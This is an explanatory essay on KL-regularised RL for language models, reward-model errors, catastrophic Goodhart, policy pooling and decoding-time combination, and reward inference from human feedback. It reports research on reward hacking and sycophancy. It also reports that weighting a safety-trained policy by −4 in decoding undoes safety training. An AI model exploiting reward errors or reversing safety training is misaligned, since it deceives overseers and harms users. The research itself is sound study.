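Nobody can calculate the exact KL divergence between a large language model being trained (the policy) and its reference model, because it is an average over every possible text. Training programs estimate it from texts the policy has just written. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examine two common estimates, both of which are correct on average. K1 is the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference's. K3 is reference/policy − 1 − log(reference/policy), which is never negative and usually less noisy.

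Training, however, uses the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model, and a correct estimate of the KL can give an incorrect gradient. Subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient. Adding K1 directly to the loss, which training minimises, adds noise but no penalty because its gradient averages to zero. GRPO adds K3 to the loss, which in effect penalises forward KL at each word, consistent with Vojnovic and Yun's analysis.

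Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths with each arrangement. Subtracting K3 from the reward made training collapse at every β they tried. Training was stable when they added K3 to the loss, but subtracting K1 from the reward gave better results. At a β of 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on maths tests and 19% higher on science questions outside its training. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

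In both stable arrangements, a smaller β gave higher accuracy. This makes sense when the reward is a reliable check of the answer, since a prior that favours wrong answers then only lowers accuracy. But average accuracy doesn't measure how many different solutions a model can find, so we can't tell from these results whether the weaker penalty reduced diversity.

The penalty can also steady training. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, an arithmetic game, using answers written by out-of-date copies of the model, as large training runs often do to save time. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with either of the two good arrangements at a β of 0.005. At that value, a one-point reward difference changes the target's odds by a factor of e²⁰⁰, so the prior could have had almost no effect on whether the target favored correct answers. The penalty probably helped by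 limiting each update.

Other studies suggest that the best penalty depends on what one measures. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for maths training on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more varied than was useful. In a controlled environment, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the usual penalties with one that applies only to how the model divides its probability among correct answers. The new penalty preserved more of the distinct correct answers at a similar level of correctness.

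Dymetman notes that some developers of reasoning models now recommend dropping the penalty. Their success weakens Korbak and colleagues' claim that reward maximisation needs the penalty to avoid degenerating, at least when a program can check the answers. The penalty can still matter when the reward comes from a learned model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that, without the penalty, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much worse and drifted far from the reference. The penalty was unnecessary with a reward model designed to give low scores to unfamiliar answers.

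### When rare errors are very large

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that how well the KL penalty protects against a faulty reward model depends on how quickly large errors become rare. They write the trained reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−ct).

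Suppose the probability that an answer from the reference model has a reward above t is exp(−√t), which is heavy-tailed. A policy can raise the average reward by about 10 points by giving answers with rewards above 10,000 just 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaving like the reference. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.09. If the answers have rewards above a million instead, the same gain requires them only 0.001% of the time, and the divergence falls to 0.01. A policy can achieve any gain in average reward, however large, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

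If the high scores come from errors, these policies gain almost no true value, because nearly all their answers are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In Bayesian terms, normalisation fails because a heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite for every β. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes that the target distribution is well defined only when Z is finite.

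With a light tail such as exp(−t), the same two policies would each have a KL divergence of about 10, so aiming for rarer answers no longer reduces the KL divergence needed for the gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a light-tailed reward, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering β makes the true value of the optimal policy grow without limit. They admit that independence probably fails in practice.

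They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. An automated search for texts that one of the models would overrate did find some high scores, but the texts were extraordinarily improbable. Using the best of them 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by about 13 and the reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out worse ones. The theorem proves only that catastrophic policies exist, not that training will find one.

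### Penalising large changes more heavily

KL divergence is cheap to exploit here because it averages the log of the probability ratio, and a huge ratio on a very rare answer contributes little. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace it with Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the ratio:

Dα(π, reference) = log E[(π(y)/reference(y))^α] / (α − 1)

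The average is over answers from the reference, and α is greater than 1. As α approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence. With α at 2, the penalties for the two heavy-tailed policies above rise from 0.09 and 0.01 to 86 and 977. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a family of heavy tails that includes this one, any fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in trained reward. The blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* had suggested a related fix, which was to cap how much a policy may raise the odds of any action.

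They tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter model by raising a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, which keeps their order but stretches the extremes. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the results. Under the KL penalty, its scores rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. Under Rényi penalties, its scores typically rose and levelled off. The heavy tails in this experiment were artificial, but a second experiment produced them by training a model to find nonsensical sequences that a reward model overrates, and the pattern was similar. Another AI model scored the results in both experiments, so the evidence about what people would prefer is indirect.

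Changing the penalty also changes how rewards combine. The optimum is now the reference multiplied by a power of the amount by which the reward exceeds a threshold, and answers below the threshold get zero probability. Adding two rewards therefore no longer multiplies two likelihoods, so the new penalty protects against heavy tails but loses the simple Bayesian interpretation.

### Sampling from the posterior

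Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and sample from the target when a user asks a question. Korbak and colleagues classify such methods as the sampling side of Bayesian inference. The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which draws an answer from the reference, accepts it with probability exp((r − highest reward)/β), and tries again if the answer is rejected. For the chatbot at a β of 1, this accepts every excellent answer, 37% of decent ones and 14% of vague ones. It needs about four attempts per accepted answer, or about ten at a β of 0.5, and could need millions for a problem that the model rarely solves.

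Sequential Monte Carlo saves computation by evaluating drafts before they are finished. It generates many answers in parallel and, after every few words, copies the promising drafts and drops the weak ones. Ideally, it weights each draft by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish it. This average is the backward message from control as inference, with a draft in place of a state.

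Suppose the chatbot's vague and excellent answers both begin "Let me check", while the decent answer begins "You can". Of 1,000 drafts, about 750 begin "Let me check". At a β of 1, those drafts have an average weight of 1.43, compared with 2.72 for the drafts that begin "You can", so after resampling about 610 of the 1,000 begin "Let me check". Once the answers are complete, the method corrects the weights using the actual rewards, and the proportions of vague, decent and excellent answers approach the target's 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. In a real model, the average weight has to be estimated. With a poor estimate, the method can discard drafts that would have ended well, and it then needs many more drafts to get close to the target.

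Best-of-n sampling, which is simpler still, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With four draws, the chatbot would give the decent answer 57% of the time. The target probability of that answer is at most about 40% for any β, so best-of-n does not sample exactly from this posterior. As a built-in safeguard, it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was before. Zhang and colleagues show that, for the heavy tails they study, the expected reward of best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n.

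Even a perfect sampler reproduces the reward's mistakes, which can do damage without being heavy-tailed. If 1% of the reference's answers are bad but score one point higher than the good ones, then with β = 0.1 more than 99% of the target's answers are bad. An expert who checked 100 answers from the reference might see one such mistake or none. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling to find such mistakes before the final round of training.

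The researchers consider a range of rewards close to the AI judge's and, for each text, calculate the highest probability that any of the corresponding targets would give it. Sampling in proportion to these maximum probabilities yields examples of what training might favour, including texts that the reference rarely produces. One way is to sample from a model trained on the judge's scores and accept less probable texts more often. Experts label the samples, and the researchers use the labels to correct the judge. The method assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen range, which they admit is usually impossible to verify. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, correcting the judge with these samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with ordinary samples from the reference did not.

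## Multiplying or averaging the outputs of several policies

An engineer with two rewards can add them and train one policy on the sum, or train a separate policy on each reward and combine the policies' outputs. The second approach lets her change the balance between the rewards later without retraining. Long before language models existed, statisticians studied the similar problem of combining several experts' probabilities into a single distribution.

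### Pooling expert opinions

Suppose two doctors examine a patient, and each gives probabilities for three possible causes of the illness. A linear pool takes the weighted average of their probabilities, with weights that add up to one:

linear(x) = w₁ × p₁(x) + w₂ × p₂(x)

A logarithmic pool raises each doctor's probability to the power of that doctor's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them:

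logarithmic(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call this geometric pooling when the exponents add up to one. They treat plain multiplication, where every exponent is one, as a separate method called multiplicative pooling.

The methods differ most when the doctors disagree almost completely.

| | Virus | Bacteria | Allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 99% | 1% | 0% |
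| Second doctor | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Averaged | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| Multiplied | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Multiplying makes bacteria a certainty, although both doctors think it very unlikely, because each has ruled out the diagnosis the other favours. This is right if the zeros are reliable, for example if one test has excluded an allergy and another has excluded a virus, so that only bacteria remain. But if each doctor really meant 0.1% instead of zero, multiplying gives bacteria only 5%, while the average hardly changes. Multiplying is therefore reliable only when the experts judge very small probabilities accurately.

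Now suppose the doctors disagree less. The first gives a virus 40%, bacteria 10% and an allergy 50%, while the second gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. Both think there is a 50% chance of an infection, whether viral or bacterial. Averaging keeps this at 50%, but the logarithmic pool with equal weights lowers it to 44%, and plain multiplication lowers it to 24%. The linear pool is said to preserve marginals, which here are the probabilities of groups of outcomes. McConway proved in 1981 that, under some technical conditions, only linear pools do this.

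The lower figures may be correct if the doctors saw different evidence. A virus would make the second doctor's evidence surprising and bacteria would make the first doctor's surprising, while an allergy fits both fairly well.

The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. When both doctors see a new test result, the pool gives the same answer whether they update their opinions before or after pooling them. Suppose one doctor gives an infection a 90% probability and the other 10%, and the result is four times as likely with an infection as without one. If they average first and then update, they get 80%. If they update first, they get 97% and 31%, which average 64%. The logarithmic pool with equal weights gives 80% in either order. Plain multiplication gives 80% if they pool first but 94% if they update first, because it then counts the test result twice.

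Dietrich and List argue that the choice between geometric and multiplicative pooling depends on whether the experts have the same information or private information. If they have the same information, geometric pooling with weights that add up to one avoids double counting it. Multiplication is closer to what Bayes' rule requires when their information is private, but experts usually still share a prior, which multiplication counts more than once.

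Suppose 1% of patients have a rare disease. Each doctor runs a different test, the tests are independent given the patient's condition, and each result raises the probability from 1% to 50%. Each result must have multiplied the odds by 99, so together they take the odds from 1:99 to 99:1, a probability of 99%. But multiplying the doctors' probabilities gives only 50%, because both opinions already include the 1% prior. The correct formula removes one copy of it:

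combined(x) ∝ p₁(x) × p₂(x) / prior(x)

### Doing both tasks or either one

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the product of experts to build a strong model from many weak ones. Each expert can specialise in one feature of the data, and the product gives high probability only to items that are plausible under every expert. In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) describe a product as roughly the intersection of its experts and a mixture as their union. To draw a horse on a beach or a grass plain, but not on a sunny day, they multiply the distribution for "a horse" by the average of the distributions for the two landscapes, then divide by a power of the distribution for "sunny".

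Engineers can combine robot controllers in both ways. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), shows how to do one task or another within the class of problems where the Bellman equation becomes linear. The tasks must share the same dynamics and running costs and differ only in the cost of the final state. Define the desirability of a state x for task k as

zₖ(x) = exp(−lowest expected future cost from x in task k)

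If the exponentiated final reward of the new task is a weighted sum of the exponentiated final rewards of the old ones, the new task's desirability is the sum of the old desirabilities with the same weights. The best controller for the new task is then exactly a mixture of the old controllers, where controller k's share in state x is proportional to its task's weight times its task's desirability, wₖ × zₖ(x).

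These shares change as the robot moves. Suppose its hand can reach for either of two cups. If the two controllers are weighted equally and the hand's current position has a desirability of 0.6 for the left cup and 0.2 for the right, the combined controller draws the next position from the left cup controller's distribution 75% of the time. In Todorov's simulation of an arm with two distant targets, the hand went to one or the other depending on where it started, and it could switch targets if something pushed it. A fixed average of the two controllers would keep the same shares even when the hand was about to touch a cup.

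Robots more often have to do two things at once. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, combine policies for this purpose by averaging their soft Q-values, the predictions of future reward and entropy from the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = ½ × Q₁(s, a) + ½ × Q₂(s, a)

A policy that chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q) is then a logarithmic pool of the original policies in each state, with equal weights.

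The method is only approximate. Q₁ assumes that the robot will devote the rest of its time to the first task, and Q₂ assumes the same for the second. No single future satisfies both assumptions, so the average can be too high but never too low. In a given state, the averaged Q-values overestimate what the robot can achieve by an amount that depends on

D(π₁, π₂) = −2 × log Σ √(π₁(a) × π₂(a))

This is the Rényi divergence with α = ½. It is zero if the policies agree and infinite if they have no action in common. Haarnoja and colleagues bound the total error by adding up these divergences along the worst possible future path, discounting later ones. They then accumulate these errors to bound how much reward the combined policy can lose. They admit this second bound is probably quite loose, but it suggests that policies with some randomness are easier to combine than policies that always choose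 the same action.

In a simulation, some policies learned to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position, and another learned to push it to a given vertical position. The combined policies moved it to the intersection about as accurately as policies trained directly on both goals. Policies without randomness also combined reasonably well in this simple task, although the bound doesn't guarantee that they will.

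They then tried the method on a real robot arm that had to stack Lego blocks behind an obstacle, with ten trials per policy. A policy trained only to stack hit the obstacle every time but stacked the blocks in three trials. A policy trained to avoid the obstacle never stacked the blocks. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten trials.

### Counting the reference model once

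When two language models start from the same reference model, it plays the part of the doctors' shared prior. If training with a KL penalty reaches its target, each policy is proportional to the reference times its own exponentiated reward. Multiplying the two policies, π₁ and π₂, gives reference(y)² × exp((r₁(y) + r₂(y))/β). The rewards add up correctly, but the reference appears twice. To get the target for the summed reward, we have to divide by it:

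combined(y) ∝ π₁(y) × π₂(y) / reference(y)

Double counting does harm even when the rewards contain no information. If both rewards are zero for every answer, both policies stay identical to the reference. The shop's chatbot starts out giving the vague answer 70% of the time, and multiplying two unchanged copies of it would raise that to 88%.

Suppose β is 1 and the first reward is the quality score from before, which gives 0, 1 and 2 points to the vague, decent and excellent answers. A second reward, for friendliness, gives 1 point to the excellent answer and 0 to the others.

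| Policy | Vague | Decent | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Trained on quality | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Trained on friendliness | 64% | 23% | 13% |
| The two multiplied | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| Multiplied and divided by the reference | 29% | 29% | 42% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 52% | 31% | 17% |

Both rewards favour the excellent answer, but plain multiplication makes it less likely than either trained policy does. The logarithmic pool gives the target for the average of the rewards, which is weaker than the target for their sum. An equally weighted linear pool would give the same rounded percentages as the logarithmic pool, because these two policies are fairly similar.

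Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derive the rule for any weights:

combined(y) ∝ reference(y)^(1 − w₁ − w₂) × π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂

This is the target for the reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. The reference cancels out when the weights add up to one. When both weights are one, its exponent is −1, which makes the result sensitive to small errors in the reference's probabilities. If the reference gives some strange answer a probability of 0.00001 when 0.0001 would be right, and the trained policies don't share the mistake, the combination overweights that answer by a factor of ten.

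The rule also depends on the penalty that kept each policy near the reference. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) show why with an example in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. One reward gives 1 point to answer A and −1 to answer B, and a second reward does the reverse. Both give half a point to answer C and nothing to answer D. Without a penalty, the policy trained on the first reward always gives A, and the policy trained on the second always gives B. C has the highest average reward, but both policies give C and D zero probability, so no method that sees only the policies can reliably find C. With a KL penalty, each policy keeps some probability on every answer, and the ratio of its probabilities to the reference's reveals the differences in reward.

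### Combining models as they write

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results into probabilities. Adding two models' logits therefore multiplies their next-token probabilities.

Liu and colleagues use this to adjust the strength of training after it has finished. They calculate each next token from

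λ × (trained model's logits) + (1 − λ) × (reference's logits)

which approximates a model trained with a penalty of β/λ. To test the approximation, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts with several penalties and compared each with the corresponding mixture. An AI judge gave the two similar win rates, even when λ was well above one. On a second measure, which checks whether a model gives the better of two summaries a higher probability, the gap grew as λ increased. A chat model began to lose coherence at a λ of 10. Since this method runs two models, it doubles the time and memory needed to write an answer. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find a promising penalty and then training one model with that penalty.

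Shi and colleagues combine policies trained on different rewards by multiplying their next-token probabilities, each raised to a weight, where the weights add up to one. They tested this method, called multi-objective decoding, on an assistant with separate rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, the method earned 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the three models' parameters. Training a new model on the combined reward struck a better balance between harmlessness and humour, but it requires a separate training run for every set of weights.

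A combination can be better or worse than all of its members. Shi and colleagues combined three models, one trained for coding, one for safety and one on general feedback. With nearly equal weights, the combination scored 55.7 on a set of reasoning problems, while the best single model scored 49.4. But it scored only 22.0 on coding, below all three models. With three quarters of the weight on the coding model, the coding score rose to 45.1, above the 41.7 that model scored alone. The coding model was trained on examples rather than a reward, so the derivation above applies only loosely here.

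The weights can also be negative. When Shi and colleagues gave a policy trained for safety a weight of −4 and one trained for quality a weight of 5, the answers became much more harmful. Someone with access to both models could therefore reverse safety training without having to train a model.

They also prove a limit on how much imperfect training can reduce performance. Suppose the log-probability that each policy gives to any answer is within L of the ideal, and the KL divergence from the reference to each policy, trained or ideal, is at most C. The product of the policies then loses at most 2 × exp(C) × L on the combined objective. This is about 5 times L when C is 1, but about 300 times L when C is 5, so the guarantee is useful only for policies that stay close to the reference. The guarantee also applies to products of probabilities for whole answers, whereas their algorithm multiplies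 the probabilities of single tokens.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) re-estimates the weights for every block of tokens to favor whichever objective is doing worst. In a test with up to ten objectives, which were values, rights and duties, the lowest-scoring objective did better than it did with equal weights, but both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew.

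Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, combine small sets of extra parameters inside one model, so the combination takes no more compute to run than a single model. They report better trade-offs than either multi-objective decoding or averaging the parameters. However, because the combination happens inside the network, the result is no longer a product or average of known policies, and one can't read its weights as exponents on likelihoods.

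### Mixing policies during training

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that engineers should keep rewards apart during training too. When conflicting rewards go into one sum, they say, each update is a compromise that serves none of the rewards well. Their method, PRISM, trains a positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy for answers that fail on any of them. It combines them as

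combined(y) ∝ π₁(y)^α₁ × … × π_N(y)^α_N / negative(y)^γ

The exponents α add up to 1 + γ, so the reference policy cancels out. All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix selects which policy the network computes. The combined policy generates the training answers and then becomes the reference policy for the next round.

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with three methods that merge the rewards first. Two used GRPO, one with the sum of the rewards and one with their product. The third, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group of answers before adding the rewards together. On science questions, with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B as the starting model, PRISM scored 62.7 overall and the best competitor scored 45.0.

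Most of this gain came from formatting. On the harder of the two tests, 81% of PRISM's answers had the required format, compared with 28% for the best competitor. But only 33% of PRISM's answers were correct, compared with 31% for the competitor. The gain with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was just 0.6 points. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Liang and colleagues report 71.3 for PRISM against 63.3, but averaging PRISM's component scores the same way as the other methods' gives about 65.9.

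On tool use, PRISM and GDPO were close. PRISM scored 36.2% on one measure of correctness and 53.5% on another, while GDPO scored 36.4% and 52.1%. Removing the negative policy lowered PRISM's scores to 34.8% and 52.8%. The weights gave some control after training, since raising the weight on correctness, format or length gave the best result on that measure among the three settings tested.

These results don't show that multiplying policies is better in principle than adding rewards. In Liang and colleagues' derivation, the combined policy is also the optimum for a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty for answers that fail badly on any of them. If PRISM outperforms a plain sum, the reason must be that penalty or the way training approaches the optimum. Separate updates may well reduce interference, as they argue, but PRISM also uses more computation because it runs every policy for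 every token.

The training also departs from the derivation, which assumes that each policy is the reference multiplied by an exponentiated reward. The training objective is a form of GRPO without an explicit KL penalty, and the reference changes every round. If every round reached its optimum exactly, ten rounds would count each reward ten times, so the final policy would be much more extreme than one would expect from the weights.

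### Token by token or whole texts

The formulas for combining policies apply to whole texts, but the methods of Liu, Shi and Liang and their colleagues all combine next-token probabilities. The two approaches can give different answers, even when both policies are perfect.

Suppose two policies write texts of two tokens. Both are equally likely to start with a or b. After a, the first policy gives the two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After b, both policies give each token a probability of 0.5.

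If we multiply token by token, a has a probability of 0.5, because the policies agree completely about the first token. Now multiply the probabilities of whole texts. Each text that starts with a has a probability of 0.45 under one policy and 0.05 under the other, so its product is 0.0225. Each text that starts with b has a product of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. There are two texts of each kind, so after rescaling, the probability of a is

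0.045 / (0.045 + 0.125) = 0.26

If the reference gives all four texts the same probability, dividing by it changes nothing. Using weights of one half, as in multi-objective decoding, gives 0.375 for the whole texts and still 0.5 for the single tokens.

The whole-text product avoids a because the policies will disagree about what comes next. Token-by-token multiplication doesn't account for this disagreement until the model has chosen a. As in the doctors' infection problem, this happens because logarithmic pools don't preserve marginals, and the probability of the first token is a marginal, a sum over all the texts that begin with it. Haarnoja and colleagues' error has the same source, since their averaged Q-values leave out future disagreement between the policies.

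To choose the first token correctly, we would have to multiply its score by the sum, over all possible continuations, of the product of the two policies' probabilities. This sum is 0.18 after a and 0.5 after b. It plays the same role as the backward message in control as inference, and a real model has far too many continuations to add up. The rescaling is constant for whole answers to one question, but for the next token it depends on the text so far. Liang and colleagues treat it as a constant that disappears when they combine logits.

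The gap can grow quickly with length. If the policies disagreed in the same way on each of the ten tokens after a, and remained undecided on each of the ten tokens after b, about one in 27,000 texts sampled from the whole-text product would start with a, compared with half of those sampled token by token. The difference is small if the policies mostly agree, or if they disagree equally after every beginning, which may be why Liu and colleagues' mixtures behaved so much like retrained models. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may make the results worse.

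Du and colleagues found the same problem in diffusion models, which make an image by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the model estimates the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Adding two models' directions is equivalent to multiplying their distributions over noisy images. But correct sampling requires the distribution obtained by multiplying the clean-image distributions first and then adding noise. Adding noise averages over clean images, so the two orders generally give different distributions, just as they do for marginals.

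One remedy is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes many small random changes to samples so that they gradually come to follow a chosen distribution. At every noise level, that distribution is the product of the noisy distributions. As the noise disappears, it becomes the product of the clean distributions, which is the intended target. On simple two-dimensional examples, MCMC gave much better samples than the ordinary method, even with the same amount of computation.

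Du and colleagues also trained a model to draw an image with an object at one given location, then combined copies of it to place several objects. They divided out the shared distribution over images, as one should with a reference model. With five locations, the ordinary method put every object in the right place 57% of the time. Using their best sampler and a model that estimates unnormalised probabilities directly raised this to 73%. But the same changes raised accuracy from 71% to 92% with only one location, where there was nothing to multiply, so part of the improvement came from better sampling in general. Their samplers can also take five times as long.

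An engineer can generate text token by token and correct the proportions afterwards. She weights each finished text by its whole-text product divided by the probability that the token-by-token method generates it. In the example, the weight is 0.09 for texts that start with a and 0.25 for those that start with b. Choosing among many finished texts in proportion to these weights brings the share that start with a back to 26%. The weights usually vary much more in longer texts, so she needs many more samples. Sequential Monte Carlo can waste fewer samples by reweighting unfinished texts during generation, if it has a good estimate of how much the policies will disagree later.

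## Learning one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops

The policies in the previous section came from rewards that someone had already chosen. Often nobody has written down the reward function R, and a robot has to infer it from what people do, as in the example of the cook watching her neighbour order curry. Each piece of feedback is something a person did, so we can test a likelihood against behaviour instead of assuming it.

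### Feedback as a choice

In the reward-rational choice framework of Jeon and colleagues, the set of options is explicit when a person picks the better of two trajectories. It is implicit when a person demonstrates a route, because she could have shown any other, or switches the robot off, because she could have left it on.

R scores only trajectories, so pressing a button has no reward of its own. A grounding function therefore translates each option into a trajectory. Pressing "off" becomes the path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing becomes the path the robot was about to complete. The probability of choosing option c is then

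p(c | R) = exp(b × R(trajectory for c)) / Σ exp(b × R(trajectory for c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′. The rationality coefficient b is the inverse of a temperature. At zero the person chooses at random, and as b grows she almost always chooses the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that people fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average, and then taking the most evenly spread distribution that fits.

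An implicit set is a guess about which options the person considered. Suppose a robot's owner demonstrates a long route because she doesn't know about the side door. If the robot assumes she did know, it will conclude that she dislikes the door. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such errors and finds that some kinds neither help nor harm on average.

If the pieces of feedback are independent given R, their likelihoods multiply. Suppose a robot carries tea to the living room. Its owner cares most about either keeping the rug clean or speed, and the robot initially assigns these equal probability.

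| Feedback | Probability if she cares about the rug | Probability if she cares about speed | Belief in "rug" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| She demonstrates a route around the rug | 0.7 | 0.4 | 64% |
| She prefers a quick route to a slow one | 0.6 | 0.9 | 54% |
| She stops the robot near the rug | 0.5 | 0.3 | 66% |

The products are 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21 and 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.108, and 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.108) = 66%. Nobody had to decide how much a demonstration counts compared with a stop, because each likelihood is already a probability. Doubling the weight of the demonstration would raise the result to 77%, as if the owner had given it twice.

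### Four likelihoods

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, apply this product to four kinds of feedback, using neural networks to represent the reward. For comparisons they use the Bradley-Terry model with a coefficient b. For demonstrations they multiply the probabilities of the person's actions:

p(demonstration | R) = product over steps of exp(b × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(b × Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the highest expected future reward after taking action a in state s. Jeon and colleagues instead treat a demonstration as one choice among whole trajectories. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that this doesn't suit an environment with chance events. A demonstrator can't choose a whole trajectory when part of it depends on chance, such as whether the wheels slip.

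Ratings have an order but no fixed spacing, since the step from two stars to three may be larger than the step from three to four. Baur and colleagues assume that the person perceives the trajectory's total reward with some noise and compares it with a series of cutpoints:

p(rating k | R) = F(cutpoint k − R) − F(cutpoint k−1 − R)

F is the sigmoid function. With three possible ratings, cutpoints at −1 and 1, and a trajectory worth 0.5, the probabilities are 18% for one star, 44% for two and 38% for three.

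For stops, they assume that the person loses patience as mistakes accumulate. The size of a mistake is the best available Q minus the Q of the action that the robot took. Older mistakes count for less, because each step multiplies them by a factor ρ. If the discounted total so far is M, the probability of a stop at this step is

h = 1 − exp(−λ × M)

where a larger λ means a less patient person. Suppose the robot makes a mistake of size 1 at each of two steps, with λ at 0.5 and ρ at 0.1. The probability of a stop is 39% at the first step and, if the person has waited, 42% at the second. So she stops it at exactly the second step 26% of the time and lets it continue 35% of the time. Letting it continue is evidence too.

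Ghosal and colleagues model the same button differently, assuming that the person sees the robot's whole plan and picks the best moment to end it. If she presses stop just after the robot delivers the tea, that is evidence under their model that the delivery was good and the next steps would have made things worse, whereas under Baur and colleagues' model it is evidence that the robot had already been making mistakes. Finding out which interpretation is right requires testing both models on real stops.

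### Training one reward model on all of them

Calculating the exact posterior would mean considering every possible reward function, so Baur and colleagues approximate it with variational inference, which is also used in control as inference. An encoder network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. All the feedback trains this encoder, but each kind of feedback has its own decoder, which is its likelihood formula. A second network estimates Q, which the formulas for demonstrations and stops need.

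In each training step, the program takes a batch of every kind of feedback, draws rewards from the encoder's distributions, and calculates how probable the feedback would be under those rewards. It then adjusts the networks to increase

sum over feedback types of average log-likelihood − λ_KL × KL(encoder, prior) + λ_TD × consistency

The prior for each reward is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The consistency term favors agreement between the two networks, meaning that the reward for an action should be close to its Q-value minus the discounted Q-value of the next action.

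Baur and colleagues say this removes the need to weight feedback types by hand. The likelihood terms do have no weights, but several settings still affect how much the evidence counts. Baur and colleagues tuned λ_KL and λ_TD separately for each environment and combination of feedback, searching between 0.001 and 2, although they report stable performance over a broad range of values. In an exact Bayesian calculation, λ_KL would be 1. If the approximation were otherwise perfect, setting it to 0.1 would count every piece of feedback ten times and raise the robot's belief about the rug from 66% to 99.9%.

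The product formula adds up log-likelihoods, but the paper's objective, as written, averages them within each type of feedback. With one demonstration and 64 comparisons, averaging gives the demonstration 64 times as much influence, relative to a single comparison, as the product formula would. One of the paper's hyperparameter searches includes a switch for importance weighting, which may correct this. Someone also has to choose or estimate the noise settings in the likelihoods, such as b, λ and ρ.

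### What the experiments found

Baur and colleagues tested the method on three small grid worlds and three standard control problems: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). They simulated all the feedback. After learning a reward, they trained a policy on it and measured the policy's true reward, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward.

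In the main experiment, the amount of each type of feedback was fixed, so the combination had more data than any single type. In the grid worlds, for example, the combination had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. In a second experiment, every method had the same total, 64 pieces of feedback (256 for LunarLander), and a search determined how to divide it among the types.

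| Environment | Best single type | All four types | Best single type, equal total | All four types, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 (stops) | 100.0 | 61.6 (ratings) | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 100.0 | 70.0 (comparisons) | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 (comparisons) | 95.3 | 74.5 (comparisons) | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 (demonstrations) | 97.9 | 99.8 (ratings, stops) | 99.8 |
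| CartPole | 100.0 (ratings) | 100.0 | 100.0 (all tied) | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 93.5 | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 112.4 |

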